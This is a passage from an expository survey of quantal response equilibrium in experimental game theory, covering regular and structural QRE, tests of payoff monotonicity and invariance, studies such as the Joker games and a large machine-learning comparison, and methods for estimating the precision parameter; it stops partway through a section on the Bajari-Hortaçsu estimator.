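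Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can sometimes explain most of the plausible results of an experiment. In the battle of the sexes experiment, the modest action has a payoff advantage of 2 − 8p when each player chooses it with probability p. As λ rises from zero, the logit QRE falls from p = 1/2 toward p = 1/4, so some value of λ will match any frequency in between. Payoff monotonicity, the assumption that players choose better actions more often, gives the same range by itself. The modest action is the better one only when p is below 1/4, so players can't choose it more than half the time, and they can choose it less than half the time only if p is above 1/4. The subjects chose it 37% of the time, which is evidence for payoff monotonicity but not for the logit formula in particular.

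Games with more actions can have the same problem. Haile and colleagues give an example that McKelvey and Palfrey analyzed in 1995. Each player's gain is the other's loss, so the table lists only the row player's payoffs.

| Row's payoff | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, row plays A3 and column plays B3. A2 is a terrible choice for row if there is any real chance of B2, and B1 is equally bad for column if there is any real chance of A1. The players' positions are otherwise the same, so it is enough to follow row. In the logit QRE at λ = 0.3, row plays A1 40% of the time, A2 6% and A3 54%. At λ = 1, row plays A1 16% of the time, A2 2% and A3 82%, and at λ = 2, A1 4%, A2 3% and A3 93%.

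Row rarely plays A2 at any of these precisions, but many other theories would also predict that people avoid it. If they do, only the split between A1 and A3 is left to explain, and logit's free parameter can match almost any split in which A3 is at least as common as A1. Payoff monotonicity already requires A3 to be more common, because A3 is worth more than A1 as long as column seldom plays B1. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compute the full range of outcomes their model allows in a game before interpreting its fit.

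### Regular QRE

Haile and colleagues first circulated their theorem in 2003. Goeree and colleagues responded by placing conditions directly on the quantal response function instead of on the random terms. They called a QRE that satisfies these conditions a regular QRE, and one that comes from an explicit distribution of random terms a structural QRE. The four conditions are:

- Interiority: the player chooses every action with positive probability, whatever the expected payoffs.
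- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- Payoff monotonicity: as before, the player chooses actions with higher expected payoffs more often.

Interiority and continuity are mostly technical. Interiority ensures that no observation has zero probability under the model, and continuity ensures that a fixed point exists. Responsiveness describes how a player's behaviour changes when payoffs change, so testing it requires more than one game. Researchers can test payoff monotonicity in a single game by using the opponents' observed choices to calculate each action's average payoff, then checking whether players chose actions with higher average payoffs more often.

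Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, recount that McKelvey and Palfrey had considered the structural and regular definitions equivalent, and that researchers used them interchangeably until the theorem meant they had to choose. Liu and Maccheroni also think the definitions assume different things about people. In a structural QRE, each player maximizes a payoff that includes the random term, so the player is rational given that payoff. In a regular QRE, the payoffs are fixed and the player responds to them imperfectly.

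The two approaches overlap. Goeree and colleagues show that structural QRE satisfies payoff monotonicity if the random terms are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution stays the same when we swap any two of them. To see why, suppose two actions have the same expected payoff. Since swapping their random terms changes nothing, the player must choose them equally often. If we then raise the payoff of one, the player chooses it more often and the other less often, so the better action is the more likely choice.

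Independent and identically distributed terms are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones, such as normal terms with equal averages, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. The pointers on the dial are not exchangeable, because swapping them would put the better action's pointer two units ahead instead of two units behind. The terms in nested logit aren't exchangeable either if some actions share a group and others don't.

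Exchangeability is sufficient for payoff monotonicity but not necessary. With two actions, independent normal terms with different variances also satisfy it, because each term is still equally likely to be the larger. With three actions, such terms can violate it. Goeree and colleagues consider actions worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal random terms whose variance is 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the other two. The player chooses the worst action about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never, because the middle action hardly ever looks better than the best one, while the worst sometimes does. This error structure could describe a choice between two familiar options and one whose value is hard to judge. Goeree and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour, but the example shows that payoff monotonicity can exclude plausible cases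 as well as absurd ones.

Regular QRE also permits some response functions that random terms with a fixed distribution can't produce, such as the power rule. In another example, constructed by Goeree and colleagues, making one action better can make a different action more likely. When three actions are worth 1, 0 and −1, the player chooses the best one 72% of the time. Raising the worst payoff from −1 to −0.5 increases this to 74%. If the player added random terms to the payoffs, improving the worst action could not make the best one more likely. But Haile and colleagues point out that this assumes the error distribution stays the same when the payoffs change. If the distribution can change with the payoffs, added random terms can reproduce this behaviour too.

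### Matching pennies without a formula

Payoff monotonicity is enough to rule out most outcomes of the running example. Suppose row plays Up less than half the time. Left is then the better action for column, who plays it more than half the time. But that makes Up better for row, who should then play it more than half the time, a contradiction. Row can't play Up exactly half the time either, because column would then be indifferent and play Left half the time, which again would make Up better.

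So p must be above 1/2. This makes Right the better action for column, so q must be below 1/2. Row plays Up more than half the time only if Up is better than Down, which requires q to be above 1/5.

If we draw all the possible combinations of p and q as a square with sides of length one, the regular QRE occupy a rectangle that is 1/2 wide and 3/10 high. This is 15% of the square. Uniform play is at one corner of the rectangle and the Nash equilibrium is at another. If row's prize for Up-Left is x instead of 4, with x at least 1, the lower limit on q becomes 1/(1 + x), and the rectangle's share of the square becomes

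(x − 1) / (4(x + 1)).

At x = 1 the share is zero, because both players must then choose each action exactly half the time. As x grows, the share approaches 25%.

Ochs's data fall inside the rectangle in all three 16-period blocks, although the frequency of Up in the final four periods does not. A point chosen at random from the square would have a 15% chance of landing in the rectangle. The data therefore give some support to the idea of payoff-sensitive errors, without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

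They give much less support to any particular formula. If row and column may have different precisions, logit can reach every point inside the rectangle, so it can fit any payoff-monotone result in this game perfectly. It has two free parameters to explain two frequencies, and we can always find a precision that fits each player, as we did for the third block. Goeree and colleagues show that this isn't special to logit. Probit with a separate error size for each player reaches the same points.

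Friedman and Mauersberger propose an intermediate model called symmetric QRE. In addition to the four conditions of regular QRE, they assume that both players have the same response function, that it depends only on payoff differences, and that it doesn't favor any action because of its label. They argue that a shared response function is natural when an experimenter randomly assigns people from one population to the two roles, even if those people differ in how error-prone they are.

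Under these assumptions, the player with more at stake must choose the better action more often. In the running example, this reduces the possible outcomes from 15% of the square to about 8%. The remaining outcomes form two regions that touch at p = 5/7 and q = 2/7, the logit QRE we found by hand.

Ochs's data are outside both regions in all three blocks. In the first block, Up was worth 0.83 more than Down to row players, while Right was worth only 0.05 more than Left to column players. Yet row players chose the better action 53% of the time and column players 63% of the time. Unless this is sampling error, it rules out logit, probit and every other rule that both players share and that depends only on payoff differences. Either the row players were more error-prone than the column players, or people don't respond to payoff differences measured in these units.

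### Play that structural QRE cannot produce

Researchers can restrict a model that would otherwise fit anything, but the restriction can also exclude behaviour they never meant to exclude. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, prove that this happens when researchers restrict structural QRE to error structures that always satisfy payoff monotonicity. If any player has at least three actions, some payoff-monotone behaviour is impossible under every such error structure.

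The following game has the payoffs that Velez and Brown use in their proof.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |

Column always does better with Left. If column plays Right by mistake with probability r, row's expected payoffs from Top, Middle and Bottom are 5 − 4r, 5 − 3r and 5 − r. Middle is better than Top by r, and Bottom is better than Middle by 2r. Payoff monotonicity requires only that row choose Bottom most often and Top least often.

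Suppose column plays Right 1% of the time, while row plays Top 3%, Middle 35% and Bottom 62%. Velez and Brown consider this sort of behaviour plausible because, when column is careful, row loses very little by choosing the wrong action and may choose carelessly. They cite two experiments with second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid, but fewer than 30% of bids in these experiments followed this strategy.

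Logit cannot produce these frequencies at any precision. Let t = exp(λr). The odds of Middle against Top are t, and the odds of Bottom against Middle are t², because the payoff difference is twice as large. The probabilities of the three actions are therefore proportional to 1, t and t³, and the probability of Middle is

t / (1 + t + t³) = 1 / (1/t + 1 + t²).

At t = 1 the denominator is 3, and it grows as t rises above 1 because t² increases by more than 1/t decreases. Row therefore never plays Middle more than a third of the time. If we choose λ to match the 62% for Bottom, logit predicts 24% for Middle and 14% for Top, instead of 35% and 3%.

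The limit of one-third applies to all exchangeable errors. Velez and Brown explain this with a die. There are six ways to assign any three numbers 0 < x < y to the three actions as random terms, and exchangeability makes all six equally likely, like the faces of a fair die.

| Term for Top | Term for Middle | Term for Bottom | Can row choose Middle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | y | No |
| x | 0 | y | No |
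| y | 0 | x | No |
| x | y | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | y | x | Only if y − x is more than 2r |
| y | x | 0 | Only if y − x is less than r |

In the first three cases, Bottom has both a higher payoff and a higher random term than Middle, so row never chooses Middle. The last two cases can't both lead to Middle, because y − x can't be more than 2r and less than r at the same time. At most two of the six cases lead to Middle, whichever three numbers we started with, so the probability of Middle is at most one-third.

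Velez and Brown then prove the same bound without exchangeability, assuming only that the errors produce payoff-monotone behaviour in every game with the same players and actions. In this example, at least a third of payoff-monotone outcomes exceed the bound, and some of them are very close to Nash equilibria. If column always plays Left, row is indifferent, and any mixture of row's three actions is a Nash equilibrium. Payoff-monotone behaviour can converge to the equilibrium in which row plays Middle 40% of the time and Bottom 60%, for instance, but structural QRE with errors that meet this assumption cannot.

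This is consistent with the theorem of Haile and colleagues, because some distribution of random terms makes row play Middle 35% of the time here. But in some other game, the same distribution would make players choose a worse action more often than a better one, so a researcher who insists on payoff monotonicity has to discard it.

Regular QRE avoids the limit because its response functions need not depend only on payoff differences. With r = 0.01, the three actions are worth 4.96, 4.97 and 4.99. We can give each action a weight that rises with its payoff, steeply between 4.96 and 4.97 and more gradually after that. Weights of 3, 35 and 62 produce exactly the frequencies in the example, and the rule satisfies all four conditions. The result also settles whether regular QRE and payoff-monotone structural QRE allow the same outcomes in a given game, which Goeree and colleagues had left open.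 They do when every player has two actions, but not always when someone has three.

A response function that jumps at 4.965 looks contrived, and Velez and Brown don't present an experiment in which people exceeded the limit. But they show that structural QRE can be misspecified even if players choose better actions more often. If logit or probit fitted such data badly, a researcher might wrongly conclude that people don't respond to payoffs, when the problem is how the model adds errors to those payoffs. Velez and Brown recommend comparing the behaviour that a restriction allows with the behaviour that the restricted model can generate. If the model can't generate everything the restriction allows, it contains assumptions beyond the stated one, and these need their own evidence.

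### Predictions from ranking alone

*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and colleagues, 2019) drops response functions altogether. It requires only that each player's choice probabilities have the same ranking as the expected payoffs that result from everyone's choices, so there is no precision parameter to estimate. The prediction is the set of all outcomes that meet this condition, which includes the outcomes of every QRE model that satisfies payoff monotonicity. In the running example, this set is the 15% rectangle.

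Finding this set is often easier than solving for a logit QRE, which usually requires a computer. We choose a possible ranking of each player's actions, write down the inequalities that put the expected payoffs in the same order, and see which probabilities satisfy them. If none do, we discard that ranking and try another.

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, use the same ranking condition in a theory that also allows players to have mistaken beliefs, and they show why the condition can be restrictive. A player with K actions can rank them in K! ways (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to K), and each ranking covers an equal share, 1/K!, of the player's possible choice probabilities. The outcomes that match one particular ranking for every player therefore make up at most the product of the players' shares. For two players with two actions each, this is 1/4, the limit that the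 matching pennies rectangle approaches as row's prize grows. With three actions each it is 1/36, or about 3%, and with five it is 1/14,400.

These small numbers make the theory easy to contradict in principle, but it is less informative in practice than they suggest. When two actions have almost the same expected payoff, chance can easily reverse the order of their observed frequencies, so a test must allow for sampling error. With many similar actions, such as claims one cent apart in the traveler's dilemma, some reversals are almost certain.

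A game can also have several rankings that are consistent with the payoffs, and the limit applies to each one separately. In the stag hunt with a safe payoff of 3, hunting is the better action only if the other player hunts more than three-quarters of the time. The ranking condition then allows two kinds of outcome: both players hunt more than three-quarters of the time, or both hunt less than half the time. Together these cover 31% of the possible pairs of hunting probabilities, and the condition doesn't favor either kind. The principal branch of the logit QRE selects the safe outcome, but only because logit assumes more about the errors than the ranking condition does.

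Friedman and Mauersberger observe that regular QRE, which allows essentially the same outcomes as the ranking condition, makes fairly weak predictions in many games, and that researchers therefore rarely use it in applications. A ranking can show that the row player should play Up more than half the time, but not whether to expect 55% or 95%. It also provides no measure of how error-prone people are that one could apply to another game.

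## Whether one error structure holds across games

To use a measure of error from one game in another, researchers must assume something about how the errors in the two games are related. They usually assume invariance, meaning that the joint distribution of a player's random terms does not change with the payoffs. Logit with a fixed λ satisfies it, as do probit and nested logit with fixed parameters.

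Invariance also makes QRE testable without a formula for the errors. Researchers can always find an error structure that fits the play in a single game, so if they may choose a new one for each game, they can fit any set of games. Requiring the same error structure in every game restricts how play can change when payoffs change. Invariance doesn't imply payoff monotonicity, however, because the errors may still differ between actions. One action may be much harder to judge than another, as long as this is equally true in every game.

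### Changing payoffs and removing actions

Haile and colleagues derive a test from two games that have the same actions but different payoffs. We use the observed play to calculate each action's expected payoff in both games. We then list a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from the first game to the second, starting with the largest rise. Under invariance, play must satisfy the rank-cumulative condition. The player chooses the first action on the list at least as often in the second game as in the first, and the same holds for the combined probability of the first two actions, the first three, and so on.

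To see why, take any draw of the random terms that led the player to choose one of the top two actions in the first game. That action's payoff has risen at least as much as the payoff of every action below the top two, so with the same draw it still beats all of them. The player may switch to the other top action, but not to one below. If the payoffs of A, B and C rise by 3, 1 and 0, for example, A can't become less common and C can't become more common, but B can become more or less common.

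For researchers who doubt that errors stay the same when a player's own stakes change, Haile and colleagues suggest changing only the opponent's payoffs. If the column player's payoffs change, column plays differently, which changes the row player's expected payoffs even though row's payoff table stays the same. The test then requires only that row's errors don't depend on column's payoffs.

They also propose a test that removes actions and leaves the remaining payoffs alone. It uses inequalities that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced in 1960 for individual choice. Suppose a player chooses A 90% of the time when the only alternative is B, and 90% of the time when it is C. Then B and C each beat A in 10% of draws, so A loses to one or both in at most 20%. With all three available, the player must choose A at least 80% of the time. If the data satisfy every inequality of this kind,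 some fixed error structure can explain them.

In most games, removing one of a player's actions changes how the others play, which changes the expected payoffs of that player's remaining actions. Haile and colleagues avoid this by using games in which only one player's payoffs depend on what others do, or in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. In the second kind, removing one of the first mover's actions doesn't change how the second mover responds to the remaining ones. This test needs a weaker assumption than invariance, because it never compares errors across different payoffs, but it works only in these kinds of games.

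### Cyclic monotonicity

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, compare any number of games at once. Their test starts from the average value of a player's best action, random term included:

φ(u) = E[maxⱼ (uⱼ + εⱼ)].

Here uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j and εⱼ is its random term. If uⱼ rises slightly, the maximum rises by the same amount when the player is already choosing j, and hardly ever changes otherwise. The slope of φ with respect to uⱼ is therefore πⱼ, the probability of choosing j, so the choice probabilities are the gradient of φ. For logit, φ is ln(Σₖ exp(λuₖ))/λ plus a constant, and differentiating it gives the logit formula.

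For any fixed draw of the random terms, the maximum is a convex function of the payoffs, and an average of convex functions is convex. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so if the payoffs change from u to u′,

φ(u′) ≥ φ(u) + Σⱼ πⱼ(u′ⱼ − uⱼ).

Under invariance, φ is the same function in every game. We can write this inequality for a move from game 1 to game 2 and for the move back, then add the two. The φ terms cancel, which leaves

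Σⱼ (change in πⱼ) × (change in uⱼ) ≥ 0.

On balance, then, probability must move toward actions whose expected payoffs have risen. With more games, we go around a cycle that ends where it began. Let D₁₂ be the sum of πⱼ(u′ⱼ − uⱼ) for the move from game 1 to game 2, with the probabilities taken from game 1. For three games, the condition is

D₁₂ + D₂₃ + D₃₁ ≤ 0.

The full set of these inequalities, for cycles of every length, is called cyclic monotonicity.

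When there are only two actions, the probability of one rises by as much as the other's falls. The two-game inequality then requires only that a player choose an action at least as often when its payoff advantage grows. Longer cycles impose no further restriction.

We can apply this to the row players in Ochs's experiment because the column players' behavior changed over time. Between the second and third blocks, the payoff advantage of Up fell from 0.97 to 0.51, but the row players chose it more often, with its frequency rising from 57.3% to 61.0%. If this is not sampling error, no single error structure fits both blocks. The row players may have become more precise with experience.

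With three actions, longer cycles matter. Suppose there are three games, and in each a different one of A, B and C is worth 1 while the other two are worth 0. A player chooses the good action 40% of the time, the next letter 50% of the time (with A following C), and the third action 10% of the time. Between the game where A is good and the game where B is good, A's payoff falls by 1 and its probability falls by 0.3, which adds 0.3 to the sum. B's payoff rises by 1 but its probability falls by 0.1, which subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.2, so the two-game inequality holds for this pair and, by symmetry, for the others. But in the three-game cycle, each D is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The function φ would have to rise by at least 0.1 at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

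Two games are enough to show that the choices violate the rank-cumulative condition, because the player chooses B less often when B's payoff rises the most. For two games, the condition always implies the cyclic monotonicity inequality. Melo and colleagues state that the converse also holds, but the choices in this example satisfy the inequality and violate the condition. Choices can therefore pass their test even if no fixed error structure could have produced them.

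### The Joker games

Melo and colleagues tested cyclic monotonicity on four games in which each player picks card 1, card 2 or the Joker. In the first game, row gets 30 points and column gets 10 if they pick different numbered cards or both pick the Joker. Otherwise row gets 10 and column gets 30. The other games change only some of row's payoffs. Row gets 55 when both pick the Joker in the second game, 25 when both pick the same numbered card in the third, and 20 when both pick card 1 in the fourth. In the Nash equilibrium of each game, row plays each card a third of the time.

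The subjects were 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, who switched between the two roles and played a new randomly chosen opponent each round. The four games form 6 cycles of two games, 8 of three and 6 of four. Each cycle gives one inequality per role, for a total of 40. The test statistic adds up the squared violations, after dividing each by its standard error.

For the pooled data, the test statistic was 68.2, above the 5% critical value of 30.0, so the test rejected QRE. All the violations came from the row role, while average choices in the column role satisfied all 20 inequalities.

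The averages for the third and fourth games show where the row players went wrong. The expected payoffs below are calculated from the column players' observed choices.

| Row's card | Third game: expected payoff | Third game: frequency | Fourth game: expected payoff | Fourth game: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 34% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46% | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 18.4 | 20% | 17.3 | 31% |

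Row players chose card 2 less than half as often in the fourth game as in the third, even though it was slightly worse than card 1 in the third and almost 2 points better in the fourth. No invariant error structure can produce this change. On these averages, the fourth game violates the two-game inequality when paired with any of the other three, but those three are consistent with one another. Only one of the three sessions included the fourth game, and for only ten rounds, so the rejection may partly reflect something particular to that session or a lack of practice.

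Melo and colleagues then tested each subject separately, calculating expected payoffs from the subject's own choices in the other role. They rejected quantal response for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level and for 41 at the 20% level. The results were similar when they used the actual opponents' choices or the beliefs that subjects reported. The researchers conclude that people differ in their errors, so a group can fail the test even when most of its members pass.

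The individual results support QRE less strongly than they appear to. Each subject played only 40 rounds, and those in two of the sessions played only two of the four games, which gives a single cycle for each role. In simulations, the test always rejected data designed to break every inequality, but those simulations had at least 1,000 rounds. The subjects' choices broke 42% of the inequalities on average, while someone who ignored payoffs completely would break a two-game inequality about half the time. Many subjects may have passed because 40 rounds were too few for the test to detect violations.

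A rejection is also hard to interpret, because the test assumes several things at once:

- Players respond to expected payoffs through added random terms.
- The distribution of those terms is the same in all four games.
- Players care only about expected points, or the researcher knows how they value points.
- The data come from one equilibrium in each game, not a mixture of several.
- In the pooled test, all subjects share one error structure, which is also the same in both roles.

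Melo and colleagues checked the third assumption by allowing for various degrees of risk aversion, which hardly changed the results. The individual tests don't require the last assumption, but they examine only whether a person responds suitably to the opponents' play, not whether the opponents are also in equilibrium.

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-parametric identification and testing of quantal response equilibrium*, relax more of these assumptions. They show that choices across a series of games can reveal both how a player values money and how the errors are distributed, and still leave enough information to test the model. In their matching pennies experiment, they strongly rejected logit. When they let values and errors take flexible forms and differ between people, they could not reject quantal response for 70% of participants. Assuming risk neutrality, logit errors and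 identical players led to many more rejections.

### Multiplying the payoffs

The prediction that higher stakes reduce mistakes doesn't depend on the logit form. Under invariance, the two-game inequality implies that a player's average earnings, measured in the original units, can't fall when all of the player's payoffs are scaled up by the same factor and the opponents' play stays the same.

In equilibrium, opponents also respond, so higher stakes don't always bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium. Under logit, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. In the running example, this moves row's play away from the Nash equilibrium when λ is low and towards it when λ is high.

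McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested logit's predictions about payoff size in asymmetric games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed, and found little support for them. In the published study, *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), a model in which players differ in precision fitted significantly better.

Under the power rule, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change choice probabilities. No quantal response function can be unaffected both by this change and by adding a constant to all payoffs. If a function had both properties, a payoff advantage of 0.01 would produce the same choice probabilities as an advantage of 100. Because choice probabilities are continuous in payoffs, the probability of choosing the better of two actions must approach 1/2 as its advantage shrinks to zero. That probability would therefore be 1/2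 for every advantage, and payoffs would have no effect.

### One precision for many games

A fixed λ may predict well even if it isn't exactly right. The traveler's dilemma is a favourable case, since one value of μ produced both high and low claims as the penalty changed. Haile and colleagues list several less favourable cases. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed error distribution on auction data and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they studied, and suggested that errors vary with the scale of the payoffs. In other experiments, the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

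Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared logit QRE with four other theories on their twelve games, using a single λ for all of them. The others were Nash equilibrium and the following three:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, players best respond to a small sample of their opponents' past actions.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players compare small samples of the payoffs they got from each action.
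- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse towards it, in proportion to the missed payoff. In equilibrium, the expected impulses in the two directions are equal. The theory also counts losses double, relative to the payoff a player can guarantee by always choosing the same action.

Selten and Chmura reported that impulse balance fitted best and that QRE outperformed only Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) reanalyzed the data and corrected calculation errors. Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four theories now performed about equally well. They also showed that counting losses double gave impulse balance an advantage in other experiments. When they added loss aversion to the other three theories, all three did better than impulse balance.

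A shared λ can work reasonably well for a set of similar games, but the comparison is weak evidence on whether QRE-type errors are the reason. In the running example, impulse balance predicts p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, the same as the power QRE with an exponent of 1.

In a much larger study of more varied games, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. They generated 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points and counted each player's side as a separate case, for a total of 2,416. Each participant played 20 different games, against a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end.

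Zhu and colleagues fitted each model to most of the games and used it to predict how often people chose each action in the rest. They also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory of how people play, and used its accuracy to estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable. A model's "completeness" is 0% if it does no better than predicting 50% for every action, and 100% if it does as well as the network.

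| Model | Mean squared error in new games | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Always 50% | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Logit QRE, one precision | 0.0269 | 76.5% |
| Logit QRE, one precision, risk aversion | 0.0251 | 78% |
| Logit QRE, precision varies by game | 0.0245 | 80% |
| Logit QRE, precision varies by game, risk aversion | 0.0188 | 86% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

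Nash equilibrium has a larger squared error than always predicting 50%, because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. Its 24% is the share of variation explained, which is a different measure. Logit QRE with one precision does much better, but its typical error is still about 16 percentage points. The network's typical error is about 9 points, and part of that is unavoidable because each game's observed frequencies come from only about 39 choices.

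In the models where precision varies, a second neural network sets the precision for each game from its payoffs. With risk aversion included, this lowers the typical error from about 16 to 14 points. The improvement appears in games that the network was not trained on, which makes it stronger evidence than a good fit to the training games with a free precision for each game.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for features of the games that go with low precision, using a version of the model in which players reason two steps ahead instead of reaching an equilibrium. Precision was lower when the payoffs varied more or when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and higher when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. Precision was also lower in games with a higher maximum payoff, as we would expect if people judge payoffs partly relative to the largest prize.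 Together, the selected features explain only a third of the variation in precision.

These results describe how people play games before they have experience with them. A model with a single precision and risk aversion, in which players respond as if their opponents chose at random, had a mean squared error of 0.0218, lower than that of the corresponding QRE. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, so their study can't show whether a single precision would work for games like matching pennies, on which researchers have most often tested QRE.

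### Precision that depends on the game

If one precision doesn't fit every game, researchers can try to explain why it varies. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) lets players choose their own precision. Each player takes the others' behaviour as given and weighs the benefit of fewer mistakes against the cost of avoiding them. The result is a logit QRE in which each player may have a different precision, λ. Ordinary logit QRE is a limiting case of this model.

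Suppose, for example, that each unit of precision costs 0.1 and that a player has two actions whose payoffs differ by d. The expected gain from choosing well is d times the probability of the better action. Setting the marginal benefit of precision equal to its cost gives

d² × P(1 − P) = 0.1,

where P is the probability of choosing the better action. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, there is no solution if d is below about 0.63, and the player then chooses at random.

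| Payoff difference | Chosen precision | Better action | Better action if λ is always 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 1.31 | 71% | 81% |
| 1 | 2.06 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 1.82 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 99.4% | 99.97% |

Precision (λ) rises with the stakes at first, then falls because a player who already makes few mistakes gains little from avoiding more. An analyst who estimated λ at a payoff difference of 1 would greatly overestimate how carefully the same player chooses at a difference of 0.5.

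In this more flexible model, the random terms depend on the payoffs, so invariance fails and the tests based on it no longer apply. Friedman's model satisfies only a modified version of the conditions for regular QRE. To predict play in a new game, a researcher needs to know the cost of precision, which is no easier to observe than the errors. The model also does not by itself explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found so little effect of payoff size. In the example, doubling the payoff difference from 1 to 2 still reduces mistakes from 11% to 3%. Payoff size would have no effect only if the cost of a given level of accuracy rose in proportion to the stakes.

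*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* proposes a rule for setting the precision λ that needs no cost function and no free parameter. Players become more precise only while the game is stable enough to learn from. We raise λ slowly from 0 and check whether repeated logit responses still converge to the QRE. The prediction is the QRE at the highest λ reached before convergence fails. If it never fails, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number changes the λ at which convergence fails but not the predicted play, which agrees with the findings of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber.

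In the running example, stability ends when the product of the two response slopes reaches −1, at a λ of about 1.51. At that λ, row is predicted to play Up 73% of the time and column to play Left 33% of the time. The column prediction is close to Ochs's data, but the row prediction is too high in all three blocks. Dividing only row's payoffs by four changes the predictions to 62% Up and 34% Left, much closer to the 61% and 30% in the third block. The rule therefore still depends on the scale of one player's payoffs relative to the other's.

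## Estimating precision from observed play

Researchers can't observe a player's precision directly, so they look for the λ that best accounts for how often players chose each action, usually by maximum likelihood, as McKelvey and Palfrey did in 1995. In a 2026 study in Games and Economic Behavior, Bland and Turocy show that the two common ways of estimating λ can give opposite answers for the same data.

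### The likelihood

Suppose that in the running example each role made N decisions. Row players chose Up in a share f of theirs, and column players chose Left in a share g of theirs. For any λ, the logit QRE gives a probability p of Up and a probability q of Left. If decisions are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each decision, and its logarithm is

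ln L(λ) = N [f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p) + g ln q + (1 − g) ln(1 − q)].

In a larger game, the log-likelihood is the sum of nᵢⱼ ln σᵢⱼ(λ) over all players and actions, where nᵢⱼ is the number of times player i chose action j. The estimate is the λ that maximizes this sum.

The number of decisions, N, affects significance tests but not the estimate of precision, because multiplying every count by the same number scales the log-likelihood without moving its peak. Turocy reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate for the first block of Ochs's data but got a log-likelihood of −2,796 instead of their −1,747, and could not explain the gap. Turocy had assumed 2,048 decisions per role. With 1,280, the same fit gives almost exactly −1,747.

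### Following the equilibrium curve

One way to find the peak is to move along the curve of logit QRE and compute the likelihood at each point. McKelvey and Palfrey tried a grid of values of λ, which runs into numerical problems when λ is large. Most current software uses a method introduced in Turocy's 2005 paper, *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. The method starts from a known equilibrium, usually uniform play at λ = 0, and alternates between a predictor step and a corrector step.

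The predictor step follows the slope of the curve. Let x be the log odds of Up and y the log odds of Left, so that x = λ(5q − 1) and y = λ(1 − 2p). Differentiating both equations with respect to λ gives

x′ = 5q − 1 + 5λq(1 − q)y′ and y′ = 1 − 2p − 2λp(1 − p)x′.

At λ = 1, row plays Up 72.2% of the time and column plays Left 39.1% of the time. Solving the two equations there gives x′ = 0.29 and y′ = −0.56, the rates at which the log-odds of Up and Left change with λ. If we hold these slopes constant and raise λ to 1.5, we predict 75.0% Up and 32.7% Left.

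This point is not quite an equilibrium, because the curve bends. The logit response to 32.7% Left is to play Up 72.1% of the time, compared with the predicted 75.0%. The corrector step uses Newton's method, which approximates the equilibrium equations with straight lines near the predicted point and solves those instead. One correction gives 73.1% Up and 33.3% Left, which is correct to one decimal place. If the corrector needs many rounds, the program shortens its next predictor step, and if it needs few, the program lengthens it.

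In practice, programs measure their steps along the curve instead of raising λ by a set amount, so they can follow it around a turning point. They also work with the logarithms of the probabilities, because a step in the probabilities could land below zero or above one, as *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains. The program can tell from the slopes whether the likelihood is rising or falling, so finding its peak takes almost no extra work once the program has traced the curve.

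Tracing the curve can take a long time in large games. Bland and Turocy found that their software spent most of its time computing expected payoffs, because every action has a positive probability and so every combination of actions counts. In 2016, Turocy put the practical limit at perhaps 100 strategies in total. Programs that use the structure of a particular game can handle much larger games. Bland and Turocy traced the curve for a two-bidder auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids for each bidder in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

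### Fitting a logit to observed payoffs

The other method avoids solving for an equilibrium. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed it in 2005 for data from auction experiments. In a QRE, players have correct beliefs about the probability that others choose each action, and with enough data the observed frequencies approach those probabilities. We can therefore use the observed frequencies to calculate each action's expected payoff, then hold these payoffs fixed while estimating precision.

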